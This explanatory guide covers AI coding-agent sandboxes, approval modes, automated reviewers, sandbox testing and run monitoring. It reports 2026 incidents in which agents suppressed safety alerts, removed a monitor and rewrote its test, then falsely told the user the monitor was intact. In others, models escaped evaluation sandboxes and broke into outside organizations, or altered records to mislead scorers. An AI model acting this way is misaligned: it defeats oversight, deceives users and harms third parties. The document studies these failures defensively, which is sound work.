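Codex has one setting for what the sandbox permits and another for when the agent must ask for approval. Claude Code also has a separate sandbox setting, alongside the six permission modes named in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The table pairs the closest equivalents in the two tools.

| Purpose | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Look without changing anything | Read-only: reads files; asks before edits, commands or network access | Plan: reads files and proposes a plan |
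| Ask the user | Default: edits and runs commands in the project folder; asks before editing elsewhere or using the network | Manual: reads files and runs a few harmless commands; asks before edits and other commands |
| Edit freely, ask about commands | Untrusted: edits files and runs known-safe read commands; asks about the rest | Accept edits: edits project files; asks about most commands |
| Let a second model decide | Auto-review: same sandbox as the default; a reviewer agent answers most requests to leave it | Auto: reads files and edits the project; a classifier judges nearly everything else |
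| Never ask, refuse exceptions | Never, with the sandbox on: runs whatever the sandbox permits | Don't ask: runs only what existing rules allow |
| Never ask, allow everything | Full access: no sandbox and no approvals | Bypass permissions: no prompts |

Codex's automated reviewer receives only requests that would otherwise need approval, so it depends on the sandbox to keep all other actions safe. Claude Code's automated classifier also checks shell commands, so it can offer some protection when the sandbox is off.

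In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, and newer versions start in it on every plan. Codex sent approval requests to the user by default, according to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation.

### What an acceptance rate shows

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

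The acceptance rate alone cannot show whether a user reviews approval prompts carefully. Suppose two users each see the same 1,000 prompts, of which they should refuse 20. The careful user refuses those 20 and another 50 harmless ones, preferring to do those steps differently. The careless user refuses 70 at random, which on average stops only one or two of the 20. Both have an acceptance rate of 93%.

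Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the figure may be weak evidence that they read commands carefully.

Planting a request that the user should refuse is a better test of attention. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

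This is good evidence that people miss dangerous requests, but the 13.6% figure may be too low for developers in general, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The drop over time may also be partly because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the group that reached 50.

A sandbox reduces the number of approval decisions a user has to make. With Anthropic's 84% cut in approval prompts, a user who had faced 100 would face 16. The figure counts interruptions, so it doesn't show that users judged the remaining prompts any better.

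Users also reduce interruptions themselves, often by giving up protection. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts off. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, including one that always let Codex start another copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals.

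### How a second model decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

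The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve something, and hidden instructions in a web page don't reach it directly. But the classifier also can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier may not be able to tell whose job it is.

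According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts. This gives the reviewer more evidence but also exposes it to hostile text.

Both products return a refusal to the agent with an instruction not to work around it. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews.

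Automated review removes nearly all interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Of the seven it refused, the agent found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about the other three.

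### How many harmful actions pass

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorized. It caught about 83% of them and missed about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize overwriting the project's history.

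At a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would approve 170 of 1,000 overeager attempts. This assumes that every attempt reaches the classifier, that the attempts resemble the 52 in the sample, and that the classifier performs as it did on that sample. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which would mean about 90 to 300 approved attempts. A thousand ordinary actions would include far fewer overeager attempts, and the sandbox may still stop some that the classifier approves.

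Retries make a miss more likely, so a limit on repeated refusals is useful. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent that tried up to three times would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), though real retries aren't independent.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. They warn that the reviewer gives no guarantee and is not a defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

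OpenAI also applied the reviewer to records of the July 2026 runs in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The reviewer was not active during those runs, but in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

That is weaker evidence than a percentage from a defined sample. OpenAI says "most" without giving an exact rate, so the result could include misses in an attack that about 700 agents joined. A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. Some of their early steps, such as leaving notes in the package service, used access they already had, so a reviewer that receives only requests for more access would not have examined them.

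### When the request leaves the scope unclear

An independent test found much higher miss rates on vague requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, and deliberately left some limits unstated. One request was to delete old experiment files without specifying whose, although the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own.

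The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so a person with the same information could not have known them either.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request specifying the permitted owner, environment and part of the system, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

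| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions | Missed with the original request, on repeat | Missed with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% |

The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Stronger reviewer models did not reliably help without that sentence. A user who wants old files deleted should therefore specify whose files and in which environment. But the added sentences came from the answer key, and a user's own description may be incomplete.

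Stating the scope did not fix every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A reviewer's policy should specify that low risk does not make up for missing permission.

### Consent that came too late

An approval protects the user only if it comes before the action. The Claude Code vulnerabilities described earlier allowed code to run before the user had approved it. A developer who opened a stranger's project to inspect it could have run the stranger's program before declining to trust the folder.

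Anthropic advises developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet. A project also shouldn't be able to weaken the approval process. In Claude Code, if a project file contains a setting to turn off all approval prompts, the session starts in manual mode instead.

### Permission that nobody gave

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

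In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent to search the workplace chat service Slack for employee feedback and to post nothing there while searching. When a monitoring system later stalled, the agent initially concluded that the ban on posting did not cover automatic safety alerts. It then reversed that conclusion and ordered a sub-agent to suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert.

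In the second case, a user asked a main agent to copy part of another program's design. Another agent had told the main agent never to disable the monitor, but when the main agent delegated the work, it weakened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the design it was copying. The agents then removed the monitor and replaced the test that required it with one that required its absence. The main agent later told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

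OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation. It has suggested "benign" over-persistence, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), but it is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

OpenAI already required its automated reviewer for all internal use of Codex. The reviewer either approved these changes or never received them because they needed no approval. OpenAI has since specifically instructed it to block attempts to disable monitoring. A stricter remedy would be to keep the monitor's settings where the agent has no write access, so that it could not change them however it interpreted an instruction.

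Delegation can let a sub-agent do more than the user authorized. A sub-agent receives its instructions from another agent, so a reviewer that reads only those instructions may mistake them for the user's wishes. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks a task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It checks the sub-agent's actions again before the results return to the main agent.

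### A boundary with or without exceptions

A boundary with no exceptions, like the one in Cowork's first version, suits people who can't judge whether a shell command is safe, and jobs whose needs are known in advance, such as the earlier spreadsheet analysis. It also suits dangerous tests and unattended runs, where a wrong approval could do serious harm before anyone noticed. But the agent cannot finish a task if the developer forgot to allow something it needs.

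A reviewer suits coding work, where the agent's needs are hard to predict and the developer can undo most mistakes. A human reviewer needs enough expertise to understand each request and enough time to read it properly, so the requests must be few. An automated reviewer can handle many more, but someone still has to accept that it will miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given how few dangerous commands its testers caught, that advice makes sense only if prompts to approve these changes are rare and stand out from routine ones.

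Claude Code's classifier is meant never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, and Codex's reviewer has a policy of refusing requests it rates as critical risks. A model still makes these judgments, so the most important prohibitions belong in the sandbox or in the rights attached to a credential. When harmless requests keep recurring, OpenAI recommends adjusting the limits to allow them, for example by adding one folder or one precisely specified command.

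## Testing the limits before use

A sandbox can lack a limit that its operators believe it has. In seven test runs in 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real organizations from environments that Anthropic and its partner both believed had no internet connection. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem.

### Evaluations with an open connection

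The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking.

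Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

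In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found transcripts it had missed in its review, including evidence of a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this turned up no other case as serious.

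| Model | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable, then took control of an outsider's machine | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, and took credentials and user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
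| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry; 15 outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target to an automatic shutdown, and broke into another company's system while looking for it | It recognized a real company and stopped |

Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

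### Misconfiguration and model behavior

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its prompt had misinformed the models, so they could reasonably have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had read the evidence in a biased way and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic still believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents.

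Anthropic tested whether correcting the models' false belief would stop the attacks by restarting them from points in the recorded runs with the evidence edited. At the step where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, it said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, rising to 88% when it saw stronger signs of a real network. However, it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It dropped that route every time only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

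Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but acted as though it had permission. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with that system from about 69% to 23%. A direct prohibition in the user's message cut it to zero.

When Anthropic restarted the research model from the moment it recognized the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It had looked the most encouraging in July because it was the newest of the three models and had stopped without prompting, but that original run may have been lucky.

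In another of Anthropic's comparisons, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result on its own and judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. This gap is limited evidence of bias because the copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the false statement about internet access. Some of the gap may therefore come from Anthropic's prompt. The replays avoid this problem, but each one starts partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the model may just continue the pattern.

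Some of the models also lacked a working way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but the abort command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. When Anthropic offered the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. Developers should also test the command for ending a task before use.

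In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write boundaries in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the setup is wrong, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. But an instruction's effect fades quickly. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the latest item in the model's input, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

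### Checking from inside

The most direct check is to run a harmless program where the agent's code will run and have it try what the limits forbid. The program should also try something they allow, because a sandbox that has lost its network card or mounted no folders will block everything and seem secure.

AISI's August 2025 guidance, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, divides isolation into host, network and tooling, and a developer can organize these checks the same way. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code. AISI advises matching the strength of each kind of isolation to the risk of the evaluation, and its toolkit ranges from ordinary containers to full virtual machines.

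In Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, tool calls execute in the main process outside the sandbox, and only the work a tool sends into the sandbox is isolated, as AISI's *Sandboxing* explains. A test script run inside the sandbox therefore doesn't test a tool that does its work in the main process. Testers need to attempt a forbidden action with each tool, calling it through the harness as the model would.

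Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote *SandboxEval*, a suite of 51 checks that test the sandbox itself on Linux systems. They ran it on Dyff, an AI evaluation platform that executes untrusted code under gVisor and blocks nearly all network traffic.

| What the checks attempt | Number | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read details of the system | 10 | 7 succeeded, including reading environment variables |
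| Explore folders | 6 | Succeeded, within the container |
| Read files' owners, permissions and attributes | 3 | Succeeded |
| Find, change or run files, or change their permissions | 17 | Writing possible in only two top-level system folders |
| Communicate with the outside | 8 | All refused |
| Exhaust resources, gain administrator rights or shut the system down | 7 | All refused |

A successful attempt does not always reveal a fault. Most programs need to know the time zone, and most of the details that code could read on Dyff described only its own container. But the environment variables, which are named settings that a system passes to its programs, unexpectedly included keys and internet addresses, and Rabin and colleagues had to review whether the code needed them. A developer who had checked only files and network access would have missed them.

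On a research laptop without a sandbox, every attempt at outside communication succeeded, as did the attempt to shut the machine down. The suite records "denied" whenever a check does not return the expected result, so a check that fails because of a missing library could be mistaken for a working limit. Running the same check on a machine without a sandbox, where it should succeed, rules this out.

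Rabin and colleagues used safe substitutes for the destructive checks. For example, they checked whether code had permission to write to a file instead of having it damage the file. They warn that a substitute only indicates what the real action would do. A developer who can rebuild a sandbox in minutes can run the real action on a disposable copy with no network connection.

No fixed test suite covers the openings specific to one setup. The eight communication checks would have found the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations if Anthropic had run them on the right machines. They would probably have missed the flaws in OpenAI's package service, and they would not have caught the upload from Cowork, because it went to a permitted address. Each allowlist entry therefore needs its own test, such as trying to upload a dummy file to a second account that the tester owns.

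### Checking from outside

If a program inside the sandbox sends a network request and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the request was blocked. The request may have left the sandbox, along with any data in it, with only the reply lost. To find out, the tester needs to check at the destination whether the request arrived.

The table applies both kinds of check to the earlier spreadsheet job, in which an agent reads one folder and drafts an email.

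| Limit | Attempt from inside | Confirm from outside |
|---|---|---|
| One readable folder | Open a file in the folder, then a dummy file that the tester has placed elsewhere | The host's settings share only that folder |
| No network | Contact a server that the tester runs, by name and by numerical address | The server's log shows no request from the sandbox, but does show one from an ordinary computer |
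| Caps on time and memory | Run a harmless program that exceeds each cap | The host's records show that it stopped the program |
| A mail tool that only saves drafts | Save a draft, then try to send a message to a test mailbox | The draft exists and the mailbox is empty |
| No credentials | Search files and environment variables for keys | The harness's settings pass no secrets to the sandbox |

The checks have to start from every machine the agent can control, including any it is supposed to break into. In the research model's case, the open route ran through the target machines, which had their own internet access. A connection test run only from the model's starting point could have missed that route.

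### Repeating the checks and stopping the run

Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation begins. For an everyday agent, the natural times to check are when a tool is added, a new software image is introduced, a network rule changes, or the harness or isolation engine is updated. Repairs also call for a new check. In July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access a day after evaluations resumed on the rebuilt package service.

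A setup that nobody changes also becomes less secure as researchers find flaws in its software. Arrakis, with its outdated engine, could have kept giving the same results on every configuration check. Besides rerunning the checks, developers should therefore look up the engine's version and its published flaws on a schedule.

The harness should run the checks itself and start the agent only if all of them pass. Andronchik and Lokhmakov never count an inconclusive result as a pass, and a harness shouldn't either, because a check that times out doesn't show that the limit works. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and continues when its sandbox fails to start, which is the wrong behavior for an unattended run.

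When a check reveals a gap in the sandbox, the developer has to find out how long the gap existed and what earlier runs did with it. Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations suggests that such gaps are common. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling, but it found various configuration mistakes that models had used. None of these compromised systems outside the sandbox.

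### Letting a model try to get out

Scripted checks find known kinds of openings, and a capable model may find others. Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the test closely, and it should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Partners should also confirm that the evaluation's task can be solved.

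SandboxEscapeBench, a public benchmark that AISI released in March 2026, measures whether agents can break out of containers. AISI runs each container inside a second sandbox, a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined.

A model's failure to get past the sandbox's limits is good evidence only about that model, with the time and tools it had. A stronger model is therefore as much a reason to repeat the test as a new network rule. Evaluations may also involve thousands of runs, which give an agent many more chances to get past the limits than a short trial does, so Anthropic recommends testing at length beforehand.

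### How often models cross a boundary

A model's ability to escape a sandbox is separate from its tendency to use an opening it happens to find. After its incidents, Anthropic measured that tendency in simulations, with another AI system setting up each situation.

In one of two scenarios, the model faced a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the other scenario, the model had an ordinary task, such as software or data engineering, that it could not finish without probing or breaking the sandbox.

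| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to attempt an escape, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in Anthropic's own figures. The models also rank quite differently in the two columns. Sonnet 4.6 looks fairly restrained in the hacking exercise but is the worst of the eight in ordinary work, while Mythos 5.1 drops from 33% in the hacking exercise to zero in ordinary work. A developer choosing a model for office tasks would learn little from the hacking column.

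Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in flawed environments, where cheating earned rewards, did so in 38% of runs. This supports Anthropic's suspicion that such training makes models more likely to cross boundaries. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic dropped some tasks that rewarded a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, a decision it regrets.

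A later test used a sandbox that Anthropic had weakened on purpose. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, about the same as Opus 5.5 (3.3%) and far less than Mythos 5 (39%). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the same underlying model is available to all users as Fable 5.2, with added safeguards, so the result has wide relevance.

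### What the rates leave out

A rate of 3.1% measures how often a model crosses a sandbox's limits when there is an opening. It doesn't measure how often real sandboxes have openings or how much damage a crossing would do. Reading a stray file and using someone's password could each count as one scenario.

Small rates also add up. If each run independently has a 3.1% chance of a crossing, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is 96%. Ordinary runs should carry a much lower risk than runs in a deliberately weakened sandbox, but a company may have thousands of them a day.

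A model that never tries to escape in one test may still do so in another setting. Mythos 5.1 never attempted an escape in Anthropic's ordinary-work scenario, but Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw the same model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

The hardest problem is that a model may suspect it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and according to Pogorelec, Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use.

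A model that thinks its surroundings aren't real may behave worse. In every run of Anthropic's hacking scenario that included a severely harmful action, the model believed the situation was fake in some way. In about three-quarters of those runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The environment was in fact simulated, and Anthropic notes that the automated tester was trying to draw out bad behavior, so the measured rates are probably too high for ordinary conditions.

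The measured rates can therefore be too high or too low, depending on what the model infers about the test. Comparisons between models in the same test are more reliable than the absolute rates, but they can also mislead if one model is better at detecting that it is being tested.

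## Monitoring runs and stopping them

The operator can't predict every run from tests done before use, so they also have to monitor the runs. Monitoring helps only if the record is reliable and someone who reads it can stop the agent.

### What to record, and where

A *transcript* is the harness's record of the messages, tool calls and tool results in a run. It can leave out much of what happened. If an agent runs a script that starts five other programs, the transcript may contain only the command that started the script and the text it returned. An *execution log* is a record of what ran, written by a system that the code in the sandbox cannot change.

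The log belongs outside the sandbox because code that can write to a log can often delete from it too, by mistake or on purpose. A log inside a temporary sandbox also disappears when the harness deletes the sandbox. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that agents sometimes tried to alter their own outputs and message records to mislead the automated scorer. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors use.

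The table applies five kinds of record to the earlier spreadsheet job, in which an agent reads one folder and saves one email draft.

| Event | Where to record it | What should raise a question in this job |
|---|---|---|
| Process starts | The host's kernel for a container; the Sentry under gVisor | Any program that the calculations and charts don't need |
| File changes | The host program that serves the shared folders | A write outside the one working folder |
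| Network attempts | The proxy or firewall | Any attempt, since the job needs no network |
| Use of credentials | The credential broker, or the service that accepts the credential | Anything except saving one draft |
| Tool calls | The harness | A second draft, or a call to a tool the job doesn't include |

A virtual machine's host handles only the machine's disk and network requests, so the host cannot record which programs start inside. A sensor inside the virtual machine can record them if it sends each entry out immediately, but its entries are less trustworthy once an agent has full control of the machine.

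The log should also include blocked attempts. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct connection on 9 July, two days before agents got inside Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI reports no alert from it.

Each log entry needs a time and the run's identifier, so that a reviewer can match a network request to the tool call behind it. The entry should name the credential but leave out its value, so that the log doesn't become a store of credentials. The monitoring system's credentials need protection as well. The 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

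### How Cowork's isolation kept security software out

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs. Claude in Cowork runs inside a virtual machine that this software cannot inspect, so the software detects only a single process.

Cowork's event logs, which use the OpenTelemetry standard, only partly solve this problem. Anthropic acknowledges that retrieving logs afterward is not the same as live monitoring. The exported logs can also lack details a reviewer needs, since they omit prompts and tool names by default, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork security risks to watch*.

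In June 2026, Anthropic told customers in its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, a service that lets companies retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. By July, Anthropic had added Cowork to the Compliance API. EDR software still cannot inspect the virtual machine, and it cannot monitor sessions that run in the cloud at all.

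A company that needs live monitoring should therefore settle this before deploying Cowork. It may still be able to watch the shared folder and the computer's outgoing traffic, because both pass through the host.

### The alerts around the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's monitoring raised its first alert two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The table lists the signals in OpenAI's report, with times in UTC.

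| Date | Signal | Who could have acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team, or security staff if it told them | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a *port sweep*, a search for network services that respond | On-call responders | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
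| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found unauthorized accounts and software in it | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI's security staff, by comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking about its own data |
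| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool detected unusual requests from accounts belonging to the package service | OpenAI's responders | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service | Both companies | Matched the credentials and linked the two investigations |

On 27 June, the tool worked, and the responders correctly established that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have done so because probing a network looks normal in a hacking evaluation, where agents are supposed to attack things.

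OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of the message board, although responders had found it more than a week earlier. Not knowing about it made it easier to treat the crash as a fault in one service.

By 20 July, Hugging Face had found the network name of OpenAI's package service, and OpenAI had the stolen credentials. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, the companies could have connected the cases three days sooner by exchanging technical details that day.

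The alert on 19 July came while agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43 and took control of an underlying machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert, and had fully blocked new runs by the next day.

### Delays in detection and notice

Other published incidents went unnoticed for days to months. In the table, "detection" means the agent's operator recognized the problem.

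| Incident | First action | Detection | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber range tests | 25 July | 28 July; contained about an hour after discovery | By 4 August, when AISI had told GitHub |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July, though Hugging Face already knew of the break-in |
| Anthropic's hacking evaluations, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September |
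| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, after 83 days |
| False police tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October, after 81 days |

AISI counts its one hour from the alert, which came three days after the first action. It says a monitor built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information.

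Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct the delays in reporting. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering billions of runs, but took another four weeks to report it by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

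The time needed for a review of that size explains only the delay before 12 August. A simple remedy for the rest of the delay is to have a named security contact for each major organization, or at least to phone when an email gets no reply.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic took more than two months to discover this, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

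Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behavior. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins during its hacking evaluations.

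The quickest detections in the table began with alerts about network traffic or account use. Later searches through past runs uncovered the Medicare breach and Anthropic's January incident. Live network alerts might not have caught the false tip, because submitting a form on a permitted website looks like ordinary browsing. Catching it requires a monitor that checks each action against the task's purpose, while a browsing tool that can read pages but not submit forms would prevent it.

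### Rules for stopping a run

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This monitoring had focused on internal coding and now also covers training and evaluation runs of OpenAI's most advanced models. The monitors examine tool actions as well as reasoning. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity.

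The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so under this rule the staff should have paused the run.

Whether the rule would have applied depends on the alert's severity rating. OpenAI is still developing its framework for escalating alerts, and a port sweep during a hacking evaluation might not be rated severe enough to page someone. If the rule had applied to the 19 July alert, a pause by 12:33 would have come more than two hours before agents read OpenAI's secrets.

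Under Anthropic's new rule for high-risk evaluations, a classifier checks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it automatically blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Anthropic. Claude Code's auto mode also blocks flagged actions, but it usually lets the agent try something else. Ending the task makes sense in an evaluation, because staff can repeat it after a false alarm, but would be a nuisance to a customer partway through a project.

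Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. It now asks outside evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor must know the scope of the exercise, because an attack permitted against one machine may be forbidden against another.

Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This would have prevented some of these incidents, such as a false tip from an evaluation, however slow the monitoring was, but it also rules out tests that need the live web.

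Programs that a model started may keep running after the model is stopped. Responders have to stop those programs too, isolate the machine, revoke every credential the agent could have used, and save the logs and files before rebuilding. OpenAI used files it had preserved to identify the link to Hugging Face. Material an agent leaves behind can also help later agents. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access.

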